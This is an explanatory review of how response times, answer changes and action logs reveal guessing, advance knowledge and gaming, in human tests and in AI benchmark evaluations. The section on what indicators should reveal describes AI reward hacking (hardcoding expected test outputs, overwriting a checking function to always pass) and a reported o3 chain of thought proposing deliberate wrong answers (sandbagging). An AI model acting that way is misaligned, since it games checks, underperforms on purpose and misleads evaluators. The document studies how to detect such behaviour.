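# Response times, answer changes and action logs as signs of guessing or gaming in AI evaluations

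## What process indicators are and what they are meant to detect

A process indicator is a recorded feature of how a test-taker produced an answer, rather than whether the answer was right. Examples include the time a student spends on a question and the list of files an AI system opens while repairing a program. In human testing, such records have long been used to look for guessing and cheating. AI researchers now look for similar signals when a system takes a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

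Suppose two students each get one point for marking the right option on a chemistry question, but one balanced the equation and the other had seen the answer key the night before. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give a software equivalent. An AI system that fixes a bug may have understood the fault, or it may have copied the fix from the project's git history, the stored record of the code's versions. Both fixes pass the same tests, so no statistical analysis of the pass/fail mark can show how the system arrived at the fix. Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments*, describe two people with the same wrong answer, one of whom followed a systematic but mistaken strategy while the other clicked around with little effort.

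The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, which read and write text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. A model produces tokens one at a time, as Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics*. Evaluators often draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same model may answer the same item (one question or task in a test or benchmark) differently on two runs. The chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought first. An agent is a model that uses tools in repeated steps, running a command, receiving the output and issuing the next command. While a student at a computer leaves clicks with times attached, a reasoning model leaves a token count and a chain of thought, and an agent leaves an action log, the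 ordered record of what it did.

### Timing, revisits, answer changes and action sequences

Most methods for spotting careless answers in human tests rely on response time. Welling, Gnambs and Carstensen (2023), in *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items*, define response time as the total time a person spends on an item's page, summed over every visit. Other measures split that total into parts, such as the idle time before the first click. This idle time may cover reading and the start of the solution, according to *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked*, though some people select an option first and think afterwards.

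A revisit is a return to an item after leaving it. Welling and colleagues counted one only if the person had opened another item in between, which excluded trips back to reread the passage. They counted an answer change whenever someone switched from one selected option to another. *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, a study of a US medical licensing test, used a narrower definition. It ignored changes within a single visit to exclude corrected typing errors, then sorted the remaining changes mainly by first and last answer, as wrong to right, right to wrong, or wrong to wrong. A candidate who switches between two options several times before moving on makes several answer changes under the first definition and none under the second. The counterpart in a chain of thought is an answer revision, in which the model replaces one candidate answer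 with another before giving its final answer.

Action sequences come from logs, and raw logs are messy. Hwangbo and colleagues print part of the log of an email-sorting task from the OECD's survey of adult skills. The respondent starts to drag a message 32.5 seconds after the task appears, and the message lands in its folder 3.1 seconds later. The platform recorded the drag, the opening of the folder, the drop and the change of location in four separate rows, so counting rows would overstate the number of actions. Restarting the software also resets the clock to zero. A published "number of actions" or "time to first action" therefore depends on several decisions about how to clean the log.

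### What the indicators should reveal

Guessing means answering without working on the item. On a question with four options and one right answer, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time, so guessing pulls scores towards 25%, lowering those of people who know the material and raising those of people who don't. Rapid guessing is the easiest form to notice, because the answer arrives faster than anyone could have read the item and worked on it. Welling and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the reading test answers of 1,932 people from a German student cohort into engaged and disengaged ones. Engaged answers were correct 60.2% of the time and took 30 seconds on average, compared with 19.4% and 14 seconds for disengaged answers. The model used speed and correctness to sort the answers, so part of this difference results from the sorting itself. Guesses can also be slow, which makes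 them look like real attempts to work on the item.

A person has advance knowledge if they have seen an item or its answer before the test. The equivalent for a model is contamination, which means that its training data include benchmark items or close variants. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish two degrees of contamination. If the training data include the benchmark's practice examples, the model has in effect practised the question type. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of one type may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand can complete a familiar pattern. If the training data include the test items themselves, the model can simply recall the answers. In both cases, the score rises only on the exposed material. Contamination involves no intent, and it does not show how the model reached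 a given answer, since a model may still work out an item it saw in training.

Reward hacking means getting a score or reward without doing the intended task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from eleven public datasets. In one example, a model asked to write a program that groups documents writes in the expected group numbers for the known test inputs. In another, the model overwrites the checking function so that it always reports a pass. A successful hack raises the score, sometimes to the maximum, but an unsuccessful one may leave it unchanged. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count hacks separately in passed and failed runs, because the benchmark average is not much inflated if nearly all the hacks occur in failed runs. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures the inflation directly by planting a shortcut in the public part of a dataset, leaving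 it out of the held-out part, and comparing an agent's scores on the two. Benchmark exploitation is the broader term for any way of getting a score that bypasses the capability the benchmark should measure, including contamination and reward hacking.

Deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers call sandbagging, lowers the score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 included a proposal to answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. But low scores also have many ordinary causes. The same researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in an airline customer service benchmark. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

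Clinical psychologists can test for faked incapacity using only a person's answers. Someone who does not know the answers to a forced-choice test will score at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and avoids them. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small language models with ten-option questions in four subjects. When told to underperform, none of the models scored below the 10% chance rate in any subject; the lowest score was 15.6%. One model answered E or F 58% of the time, regardless of the correct answer, compared with about 21% without the instruction. When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the least likely option, two of the three scored below chance, one of them as low as 2.4% in economics. A below-chance score is therefore strong evidence of deliberate underperformance, but a score at or above chance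 does not rule it out.

Because these states move scores in different directions, the same indicator can require opposite corrections. If a person answered very quickly because she guessed, her score probably understates her ability. Welling and colleagues found that a standard scoring model underestimated the reading ability of people who often answered without effort. If she answered quickly because she had seen the answer beforehand, her score overstates her ability, and if she is simply good at the subject, her score is accurate. *Demand-Sensitive Time Allocation in Digital Reading* lists both skill and rapid guessing as possible explanations for a short response time, and includes deeper processing, hesitation and unproductive dwelling among those for a long one. Checking whether the answer was right helps, since most blind guesses on a four-option item are wrong and most answers known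 in advance are right, but it doesn't distinguish someone who knows the subject from someone who saw the answer beforehand.

Other indicators are also hard to interpret. Welling and colleagues expected rereading the passage to be a sign of engagement, and in the raw figures it accompanied 33.7% of engaged answers and 26.0% of disengaged ones. But once the model included response time, rereading predicted disengagement. The researchers suggest that, among answers that took a similar amount of time, some rereading is aimless navigation. Reward hacking need not be quick either. In the agent runs that *BenchShield* (2026) analyses, agents did legitimate work first and exploited the scoring midway, so inspecting the final answer would not reveal the exploit.

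### What an honest answer should look like

To call an answer surprising one needs an expectation, and item response theory supplies it. This is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a right answer from a test-taker's ability and an item's properties. The two-parameter version is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The item's discrimination, $a$, is how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The chance depends on ability minus difficulty, multiplied by discrimination, and is 50% when ability equals difficulty. With $a = 2$, a person one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time, and a person two units below it about 2% of the time. A test-taker with advance knowledge would get several items right that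 were this far above their ability, while missing easier ones.

Welling and colleagues used the simpler Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, and mixed guessing into it. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a person worked on an item, $P_{\text{work}}$ the chance of success if she did, and $M$ the number of options. Then

$$P(\text{right}) = \pi \, P_{\text{work}} + (1 - \pi)\,\frac{1}{M}$$

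A person who works on nine items in ten, with a 73% chance of getting each one right, and guesses among four options on the rest gets about 68% right overall. The model uses the process indicators to estimate $\pi$, the probability that the person is working on an item. In the basic version, a longer response time raises $\pi$, and the fuller version also uses rereading, revisits and answer changes. Adding these indicators left the ability estimates practically unchanged, which suggests that response time already held most of the usable information in this test.

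### From a flag to a conclusion

An indicator is evidence of guessing or gaming only to the extent that it is more likely to appear under guessing or gaming than under honest work. The ratio of those two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. The probability that a particular answer was a guess also depends on the base rate, which is the share of guesses among all answers.

Suppose that 5% of answers are guesses, and that a flag (a response-time threshold, say) catches 80% of guesses but also 10% of other answers. For 1,000 answers the counts are:

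| | Guesses | Other answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged answers (about 30%) are guesses, so a flagged answer is still more likely to be honest than not. The flag is informative, however, because a guess is eight times as likely to be flagged as another answer. A flag therefore raises the odds that an answer is a guess from 1:19 to 8:19.

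Precision is the share of flagged cases that are guilty, here 30%. Recall is the share of guilty cases that the flag catches, here 80%. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.43, and it is low if either one is low. Accuracy is a poor measure when few cases are guilty. This flag classifies 89.5% of answers correctly, but a flag that never went off would be correct for 95%.

Many detectors give a graded suspicion score rather than a yes or no. Researchers evaluate these with the ROC AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random case of the behavior it targets higher than a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The yes/no flag in the example has an AUC of 0.85 if ties count as half. Precision, unlike the AUC, depends heavily on the base rate. The same flag would have a precision of 89% if half of all answers were guesses,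 but 7.5% if one in a hundred were.

The precision of a reward-hacking detector depends on how common hacking is. Quan and colleagues had six language models judge transcripts for reward hacking. The best of them by AUC, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962, with 93.1% accuracy and a false alarm on 3.5% of clean transcripts. The dataset had similar numbers of hacked and clean cases by design. On an even split, those figures imply a recall of about 90% and a precision of about 96%. If both error rates carried over to a benchmark where 5% of runs contain hacking, precision would fall to about 57%. *BenchShield* found hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs, or 69%, and at that rate nearly every flag would be correct. The false alarm rate also depends on the cut-off, even for a detector with a respectable AUC. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest of the six detectors, had an AUC of 0.817 and flagged 35% of the clean transcripts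 at the cut-off that Quan and colleagues applied to all six.

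## Rapid answers as a sign of guessing in human tests

Testers who look for guesses usually start with the fastest answers. The reasoning behind this practice comes from a 1997 study by Schnipke and Scrams of high-stakes, timed multiple-choice tests. According to *Modeling Student Test-Taking Motivation in the Context of an Adaptive Achievement Test* (Wise and Kingsbury, 2015), many people in that study changed their approach as the time limit drew near. At first they tried to work out each answer, which Schnipke and Scrams called solution behaviour. As time ran out, they rushed through the remaining questions, picking answers in the hope that some would be right. These late answers were right about as often as random choices would be.

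In 2005 Wise and Kong reported that people guessed rapidly throughout low-stakes tests without time pressure, not only at the end. A very short response time alone does not show why someone guessed. Someone who guesses in the last minute of an entrance exam is trying to raise her score, while someone who guesses just as quickly on question 12 of an ungraded test probably doesn't care about her score.

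### The two-state mixture

Schnipke and Scrams described the response times on an item as a mixture of two distributions, one for each way of answering. Theirs was the earliest model of this kind, according to *Testing the within state distribution in mixture models for responses*, and it used only the times, not whether the answers were right. Let $\pi$ again be the probability that a person works on the item. The density of response times at $t$ seconds, meaning how thickly answers cluster there, is

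$$f(t) = \pi f_{\text{work}}(t) + (1 - \pi) f_{\text{rapid}}(t)$$

The probability that an answer given after $t$ seconds was a rapid guess is the density of rapid guesses at $t$, multiplied by their share of all answers, divided by the overall density at $t$. Suppose that 10% of answers are rapid guesses, and that at 4 seconds the density is 0.15 for rapid guesses and 0.002 for worked answers. The probability of a rapid guess is then 0.015 / 0.0168, or 89%. If the densities at 10 seconds are 0.02 and 0.01, the probability falls to 18%.

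In the version that Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) use for simulations in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, the logarithms of the times for worked answers and for rapid guesses both follow bell curves. The curve for worked answers shifts with the person's speed and the time the item demands, while the curve for rapid guesses is the same for everyone on every item, so a long question slows only those who read it. In line with this, *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* notes that people's speed when guessing appears unrelated to their speed when solving. Wang and Xu, in *A mixture hierarchical model for response times and response accuracy*, model correctness together with time, so that both help to separate guesses from worked answers.

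### Setting the cut-off

Mixture models need large samples and a lot of computation, and they sometimes fail to converge. According to *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026), most researchers therefore use a simpler rule, which counts answers faster than a cut-off as rapid guesses and all others as solution behaviour. The simplest version applies one cut-off to every item, as in the OECD's survey of adult skills. It requires no data about individual items, but it treats a one-line sum the same as a question about a full page of text.

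Researchers can also set the cut-off by inspecting a graph of each item's response times. If the graph has two humps, one of very fast answers and one of slower ones, they put the cut-off at the lowest point between them. This takes a lot of work, and two people may read the same graph differently. Graphs for items that people can solve quickly often have only one hump. Visual inspection also tends to put the cut-off too high, so some honest answers count as guesses.

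Setting the cut-off at a fixed share of the item's mean time makes the graph unnecessary. Wise and Kingsbury used 10% of the average time students had previously taken on the item, with a maximum of 10 seconds. An item with an average of 30 seconds gets a cut-off of 3 seconds, and one with an average of 120 seconds gets 10. The 10% is a convention, and the average depends on the item's position in the test. In *Does it matter if you answer slowly?*, Verbić gave 926 primary-school pupils the same 32 questions in four different orders. One question had a median time of 56 seconds when it opened the test and 28 seconds when it came later, so a tenth of the median would be 5.6 seconds in the opening position and 2.8 seconds later on.

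Unlike those two rules, the cumulative-proportion method, which Guo and colleagues published in 2016, uses accuracy to check whether fast answers look like guesses. For every time $t$, it computes the share of correct answers among people who answered within $t$ seconds. If the fastest people guess among four options, this share starts near 25% and rises as people who worked on the item join the count. The cut-off is the last time at which the share is still at or below chance. If an item is so hard that fewer than 25% of all answers are right, the cut-off is instead the last time at which the share is still at or above chance. If the share never crosses chance, there is no cut-off.

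Researchers can also calculate a cut-off from the mixture instead of judging it from a graph. Rios and Guo's 2020 method fits two overlapping curves to the response times and puts the cut-off at the lowest point between their peaks. It does not consider whether answers are correct, and it gives no cut-off when one curve fits the data better than two or when the combined curve has no dip.

Holopainen and colleagues propose a rule that assumes neither a particular shape for the times nor chance-level accuracy among the guessers. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a share $p$ of answers is right, the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right, in bits, is

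$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Uncertainty about whether an answer is right is highest, at 1 bit, when half the answers are right. A cut-off divides the answers into a fast and a slow group, each with its own share of right answers and its own uncertainty. The mutual information is the overall uncertainty minus the average uncertainty within the two groups, weighted by their size. The method tries every cut-off in a plausible range and keeps the one with the highest mutual information. The same calculation could use token counts instead of seconds.

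Suppose that 1,000 people answer an item. The fastest 100 guess and are right 25% of the time, and the other 900 work on it and are right 65% of the time. Overall, 61% of the answers are right, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.965 bits. A time cut-off exactly between the groups reduces this by 0.043 bits. If the cut-off is too early and catches only 50 of the guessers, the reduction is 0.020 bits. If it is too late and also includes 200 people who worked on the item, the reduction is 0.011 bits.

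Real items give less clear results. Holopainen and colleagues applied the methods to Finnish students' answers to 98 multiple-choice mathematics items from the 2022 round of PISA, the OECD's international school assessment. The cumulative-proportion method produced a cut-off for 64 items and the mixture method for 68. The mutual-information method produced one for every item, but some were not sensible. The table shows three four-option items that the researchers picked to illustrate the mutual-information method's strengths and weaknesses. They also tried a version of this method that uses the chosen option instead of whether the answer was correct, and another that divides the times into three groups with two cut-offs.

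| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | 32% | 30% | 30% |
| Median response time | 39 s | 58 s | 40 s |
| Cut-off by cumulative proportion | none | 66 s | 159 s |
| Cut-off by mixture | 6 s | 17 s | none |
| Cut-off by mutual information, right or wrong | 5 s | 52 s | 102 s |
| Cut-off by mutual information, option chosen | 45 s | 14 s | 102 s |
| Lower of two cut-offs by mutual information | 132 s | 51 s | 7 s |

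A cut-off of 159 seconds on item C would label well over half the students as rapid guessers. On all three items the share of right answers is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so accuracy is little help in identifying who guessed. In such cases the mutual-information method tends to find some other division, such as one between quick, weaker students and slow, stronger ones. Each version of the method gave a plausible cut-off on one of the three items, but the researchers had to inspect the curves to decide which version to trust, which requires some of the judgement that an automatic rule should remove.

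Simulated data allow a stricter test because researchers know which answers are guesses. The mutual-information method misclassified few answers when people who worked on an item were right far more often than chance. When their accuracy was only slightly above 25% and abler people were slower, the method set the cut-off too late and misclassified many answers. The mixture method came close to the lowest achievable error whenever it gave a cut-off. However, the simulated response times came from the same family of curves that the mixture method assumes.

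### Scoring without the rapid answers

Once each item has a cut-off, Wise and Kong's measure of response-time effort is simply the share of a person's answers that were not rapid guesses. Let $SB_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ took at least the cut-off time on item $j$, and 0 otherwise. On a test of $J$ items,

$$\text{RTE}_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} SB_{ij}$$

Wise has suggested treating scores as invalid when this value is below 0.90. Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, point out that the measure suits multiple-choice items that people must answer before they can move on.

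Instead of rejecting the whole score, a tester can correct it. Wise and DeMars introduced the effort-moderated model for this purpose in *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006). With $P_{\text{work}}$ for the ordinary item response curve and $M$ for the number of options, the chance of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right}) = SB \cdot P_{\text{work}} + (1 - SB)\,\frac{1}{M}$$

The formula resembles the one Welling and colleagues used in their 2023 reading study, except that their weight was an estimated probability. Here the weight is 0 or 1, because the cut-off has already classified each answer as slow or rapid. The model uses the ordinary curve, which rises with ability, for slow answers and the constant $1/M$ for rapid ones. Because $1/M$ does not depend on ability, the rapid answers do not affect the ability estimate, and fitting this model gives the same estimate as deleting them.

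Suppose a student answers 40 four-option items. She guesses rapidly on 10, works on the other 30 and gets 24 of those right. Her response-time effort is 30/40, or 0.75. The 10 guesses will produce 2.5 right answers on average, so her expected raw score is 26.5 out of 40, or 66%, compared with 24 out of 30, or 80%, on the items she worked on. If the items are equally difficult and follow the Rasch model, the raw score puts her about 0.7 units lower on the ability scale than the effortful score does. Excluding the guesses leaves fewer items, which makes the ability estimate less precise. With an 80% success rate, its standard error is about 0.46 units on 30 items, compared with 0.40 if she had worked on all 40.

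A tester could also mark the 10 rapid answers wrong, which gives the test-taker 60%. According to *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation*, this is appropriate if she would have got those items wrong anyway, but treating them as never administered is more appropriate if nobody can tell whether she would have. The 80% score depends on the assumptions that rapid answers are right only at chance rates, that slower answers reflect effort, and that discarding the rapid ones does not bias the estimate.

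### Whether rapid answers are right only at chance rates

The largest body of evidence comes from Wise and Kingsbury, who analysed the mathematics tests of 285,230 American students in grades 2 to 12. Nearly all items had five options, so a blind guess would be right about 20% of the time. About 1% of answers were rapid, and these were right 21% of the time, compared with 52% for slower answers. Wise and Kingsbury also divided the ninth-graders into fifths by ability, which they estimated from the start of the test, before guessing could distort the estimate. Rapid answers were right 22% or 23% of the time in every group. If many of them had come from students who knew the material, the strongest group should have done better. Wise co-developed the model and worked for the test's publisher, so the evidence is not wholly independent, but the pattern is hard to explain unless most rapid answers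 were guesses.

Guessers' accuracy on individual items can be far from chance because they do not choose options evenly. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* describes an earlier study of 15 four-option items in which rapid guessers chose option B 30–40% of the time and option D 10–20% of the time. They were right 33% of the time when B was correct and 14% when D was. Their average accuracy can still be near chance, since a preference for B helps on some items and hurts on others. This preference matters most for the cumulative-proportion method, which looks for the point where accuracy departs from 25%. It affects the final score less. If all guessers share the preference regardless of ability, their chance of success on an item is still a constant, and a constant of 33% drops out of the estimate just as 25%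 does.

Fast answers by people who know the material are a bigger problem. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* examined 11 items from interactive tasks and found a possible time cut-off for only two. Those cut-offs flagged one person on one item and eight on the other. On most items, many very fast answers were right, so no clear group of rapid guessers emerged. Some tests also reward recall more than calculation. For a test that involved spotting language errors, *Identifying Ability and Nonability Groups* found signs that people either knew the rule and could find the error, or did not know it and gained nothing from more time.

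Verbić found that the meaning of a quick answer depends on how hard the question is. The median time was 38 seconds for right answers and 45 seconds for wrong ones. Right answers were significantly faster than wrong ones on 17 of the 32 questions, all of them easy, and significantly slower on three, all of them hard. Verbić suggests that pupils who could not solve a hard question gave up after a while and guessed. These times are far above any cut-off for rapid guessing, so they do not contradict the American figures. However, if a tester raised the cut-off to catch more guesses, it would also remove more and more answers to easy questions from people who knew the answer.

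A fast wrong answer isn't necessarily random. Verbić and Tomić (2009), in *Test item response time and the response likelihood*, gave a physics test to 352 eighth-graders. On one question that asked for a number, fast responders frequently gave the same wrong answer. Random guesses would have varied more, so these students more likely shared a mistake or a shortcut.

### Whether slower answers reflect effort

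Even after rapid guesses are removed, the remaining answers understate people's ability if those who begin to guess also stop trying on the questions they answer slowly. Wise and Kingsbury found that after students' first rapid guess, 81% of their later answers were slower than the cut-off, and 52% of these slower answers were right. Even after a sixth rapid guess, 67% of the remaining answers were slow, and 53% of those were right. One student worked on 5 items, guessed on nearly all of the next 25 or so, with only 4 of the guesses right, and then worked through 18 more with almost no mistakes. A model in which students never regain lost motivation would not fit this student's answers.

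The test was adaptive. It matched each new item to the current estimate of the student's ability, so that an engaged student would get about half the items right. Rapid guesses lower that estimate and lead to easier items, so a student who then tried only half as hard might still get 50% right. The researchers therefore simulated students who guessed at the same points in the test as the real ones but made a full effort on every other item. They then deleted the rapid answers from both the real and the simulated data and compared how much the scores rose. If real students had also been careless in their slower answers, their scores should have risen less than the simulated ones. They rose slightly more, which is fairly good evidence that slower answers on this test reflected effort.

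That result does not rule out slow guesses elsewhere. In the 2023 reading study, disengaged answers took 14 seconds on average, longer than most cut-offs for rapid guessing. Verbić and Tomić distinguish rapid guessing from what they call rational guessing, in which a person tries to solve the problem, fails, and then picks an answer. They gave students a quarter of a point for leaving a question blank, the average score for a blind guess among four options. Only 0.3% of responses took less than 5 seconds, compared with 5% or more in earlier low-stakes tests. The tests differed in other ways, so the incentive may not explain the whole difference. Short response times also could not show how many students guessed after thinking for a minute.

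A response-time cut-off can miss many disengaged answers. In the simulation settings used by Holopainen and colleagues, half of the disengaged answers take more than 20 seconds, while engaged answers to the quicker items cluster around 22 seconds. If 50 of 1,000 answers to one of these quicker items are disengaged, a 10-second cut-off catches about 15 of them and wrongly flags about 16 engaged answers. The settings come from an earlier simulation study, so they illustrate the problem but don't prove that cut-offs perform this badly on real tests.

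Slow guesses also tend to depend on what the person knows. *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models* argues that guesses are rarely completely random, because people use partial knowledge to compare the options or rule some out. Someone who rules out two wrong options out of four and guesses between the other two has a 50% chance of being right. That answer reflects some ability, so neither "guessed" nor "known" describes it well. In *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models*, the effort-moderated model keeps the probability that a slow answer is correct above zero, even at very low ability. This allows for some lucky guesses among the slow answers but does not identify them.

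### Whether discarding rapid answers biases the estimate

Deleting rapid guesses does not bias a test-taker's score if her decision to guess on an item is unrelated to whether she would have got it right, after accounting for her ability and the item's difficulty. This may be the case when she guesses because she is bored or wants to leave early. Deletion can bias the score if she guesses on the questions she recognises as too hard for her.

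Suppose that the student in the example skimmed all 40 questions and guessed on the 10 about a topic she had never studied, and that she would have got 2 of those right if she had worked on them. Her score with full effort would have been 26 out of 40, or 65%, so the corrected score of 80% would be too high and the raw score of 66% would be nearly right. An item response model can use item difficulty to account for questions that are hard for everyone, but not for a gap in one student's knowledge that makes some questions harder for her than for others of the same overall ability.

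Wise and Kingsbury's simulation shows how well the correction can work when the premise holds. In the table, 10 points equal one unit on the Rasch ability scale.

| Response-time effort | Average understatement, all answers | Average understatement, slower answers only | 95% intervals containing the true ability, all answers | 95% intervals containing the true ability, slower answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
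| Below 0.50 | 16.1 points | −0.1 points | 16% | 95% |
| 0.70–0.80 | 3.9 points | −0.1 points | 70% | 94% |
| 0.90–1.00 | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 94% | 95% |

The ordinary score is far too low for people who guess a lot, and its reported margin of error does not reflect this. The corrected score has a wider margin: for the group below 0.50, the standard error was 5.4 points instead of 3.1. But the simulation placed guesses regardless of whether the simulated student would have known the answer, so it could not show the bias in the example above. *Investigating the Impact of Noneffortful Responses on Individual-Level Scores* (2021) also found that the effort-moderated model reduces the effect of guessing on scores, particularly when its assumptions are met.

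Evidence on which items people guess is mixed. Among the 5,567 real students with an effort below 0.90, Wise and Kingsbury found an average correlation of −0.05 between each student's rapid guesses and the difficulty of the items, so these students did not guess more on harder items. However, an adaptive test is poorly suited to finding such a link because it avoids items far above a student's level and gives easier items after a run of guesses, which pushes the correlation down. Welling, Zink and Gnambs reviewed other large assessments and report that people usually make more rapid guesses on harder items and that more able people guess less.

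A link between rapid guessing and ability does not by itself necessarily bias a person's estimated ability, since the answers left after removing rapid guesses still measure it. But it does affect statistics about items and groups. When weaker people guess more, the remaining answers to an item come disproportionately from stronger people, so the raw percentage of right answers makes the item look too easy. Welling and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test several corrections for group comparisons. Removing individual rapid guesses worked well, with or without an adjustment for each person's overall effort, but that adjustment alone was not enough.

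The choice of correction can change conclusions about groups. Welling and colleagues cite an analysis of PISA in which boys made more rapid guesses than girls, independently of ability. Accounting for this shifted scores in boys' favour by up to 36% of a standard deviation in mathematics and 40% in science. The corrected comparison is fairer if the boys guessed out of indifference, but it credits them with knowledge they lacked if they guessed mainly on questions they could not have answered. We cannot tell from response times alone which was the case.

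## Unusually fast correct answers as a sign of advance knowledge

Most rapid guesses are wrong, but a candidate who saw an item before the exam is likely to answer it correctly and faster than her usual pace, though not necessarily fast in absolute terms. The 10% rule for rapid guesses flags only answers given in less than 10% of an item's average time, so it would miss a right answer after 15 seconds to an item that takes 60 on average. *Testing for Aberrant Behavior in Response Time Modeling* gives a quick right answer to a difficult question as an example of what advance knowledge may produce, and treats this separately from rapid guessing. Several quick right answers are also unlikely to be luck, since someone guessing blindly among four options gets eight in a row right about once in 65,000 attempts.

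Flagging weak candidates who answer hard questions correctly, without considering response times, usually catches few cheats and raises many false alarms, according to Qian and colleagues (2016) in *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*. They suggest that response times may help. To use them, investigators need an expected time for each person on each item.

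### The expected time for a person and an item

The usual source of that expectation is a model by van der Linden, in *A lognormal model for response times on test items* (2006), who applied it to an adaptive test from the US armed services' aptitude battery. In the notation of *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Random Guessing Behaviors*, the time $T_{ij}$ that person $i$ takes on item $j$ follows

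$$\log T_{ij} \sim N\left(\beta_j - \tau_i,\ \frac{1}{\kappa_j^2}\right)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the item's time demand, $\tau_i$ is the person's speed, and $\kappa_j$ is the item's precision, which is high when people of equal speed take similar times. The logarithm of the time follows a bell curve centred on time demand minus speed. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so half the expected time is as far from the centre as twice the expected time.

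The standardised residual measures how far an actual time $t_{ij}$ lies from the expected one, in standard deviations:

$$z_{ij} = \kappa_j\left[\log t_{ij} - (\beta_j - \tau_i)\right]$$

An item that normally takes about 60 seconds has a $\beta$ of 4.1, and a person of average speed has a $\tau$ of 0. If the item's precision is 2, about two-thirds of people of average speed finish it in 36 to 99 seconds. If one of them answers in 15 seconds, the logarithm of her time is 2.7 and her residual is 2 × (2.7 − 4.1), or −2.8. Someone who usually works twice as fast as average has an expected time of 30 seconds, so the same 15-second answer gives a residual of only −1.4.

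*A New Fit Assessment Framework for Common Factor Models Using Generalized Residuals* (2025) still lists this model among the most widely used for response times. Investigators are interested in very short times, so that is where the model's fit matters most. Its curve allows times close to zero, for example, although reading a question and clicking an option always takes longer than that.

In 2007 van der Linden joined the lognormal model to item response theory. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (2009), he describes the combined model as a hierarchy. Response times and answers each have their own model, and a second level describes how the parameters of the two models vary together. For test-takers, this level contains the correlation between speed and ability. In *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, Chen, Lu and Moustaki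 (2019) estimated this correlation at 0.41 in a professional licensing exam. By their estimates, a candidate one standard deviation above average in ability needs about 18% less time than an average candidate. However, Verbić found practically no correlation between ability and response time in his ungraded test of primary-school pupils.

In the model, a person's time on an item is independent of whether she gets it right, given her speed and ability, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. Under the Rasch model, someone whose ability is two units below an item's difficulty gets it right 12% of the time. If she also has a 0.3% chance of answering within 15 seconds, she will do both about once in 3,000 attempts. However, independence can fail for innocent reasons, such as when a candidate spots a shortcut and so answers both quickly and correctly. *Statistical Tests of Conditional Independence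 Between Responses and/or Response Times* (van der Linden and Glas, 2010) provides a way to check this assumption and two related ones.

### Combining residuals over suspect items

If the model fits, 0.3% of honest answers have a residual of −2.8 or lower, so an honest candidate has a 38% chance of producing at least one on a 170-item exam. Chen and colleagues analysed an exam of that length with 1,624 candidates, for which chance alone would produce more than 700 such answers. Interruptions, lucky guesses and familiar topics would add others.

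A single residual is weaker evidence still because the person's speed is also an estimate. Van der Linden and Guo (2008), in *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing*, account for this by treating the speed as uncertain. Suppose a candidate's speed is estimated only from her times on other items, all with a precision of 2, and the estimate is average. With 20 other items, the residual for the 15-second answer shrinks from −2.8 to −2.7, and with only three it shrinks to −2.4. Their other procedure uses the hierarchical model, so that a candidate's right and wrong answers also help to estimate her speed.

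They illustrated both procedures with data from the GMAT, the business-school admission test, and measured detection of simulated cheaters in an adaptive test. Candidates in an adaptive test answer different items, so their raw times are not comparable, and each candidate's speed must be separated from the time the items require. In such a study, researchers set how fast the simulated cheaters answer, so the results depend on a guess about how much time cheating saves.

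When investigators suspect that $n$ particular items have leaked, they can add up a candidate's residuals on those items:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}$$

If the candidate's speed is known and the residuals are independent, $Z$ follows a standard normal distribution when she is honest. Chen and colleagues estimate that advance knowledge cuts the time on a leaked item by 46%, for example from 60 seconds to 32. Honest times vary so widely that this is a shift of only 0.7 standard deviations, which proves nothing on one item, but the shifts add up over many. Over the 64 items that the exam's operators believed had leaked, a cheat's $Z$ would average about −5.5.

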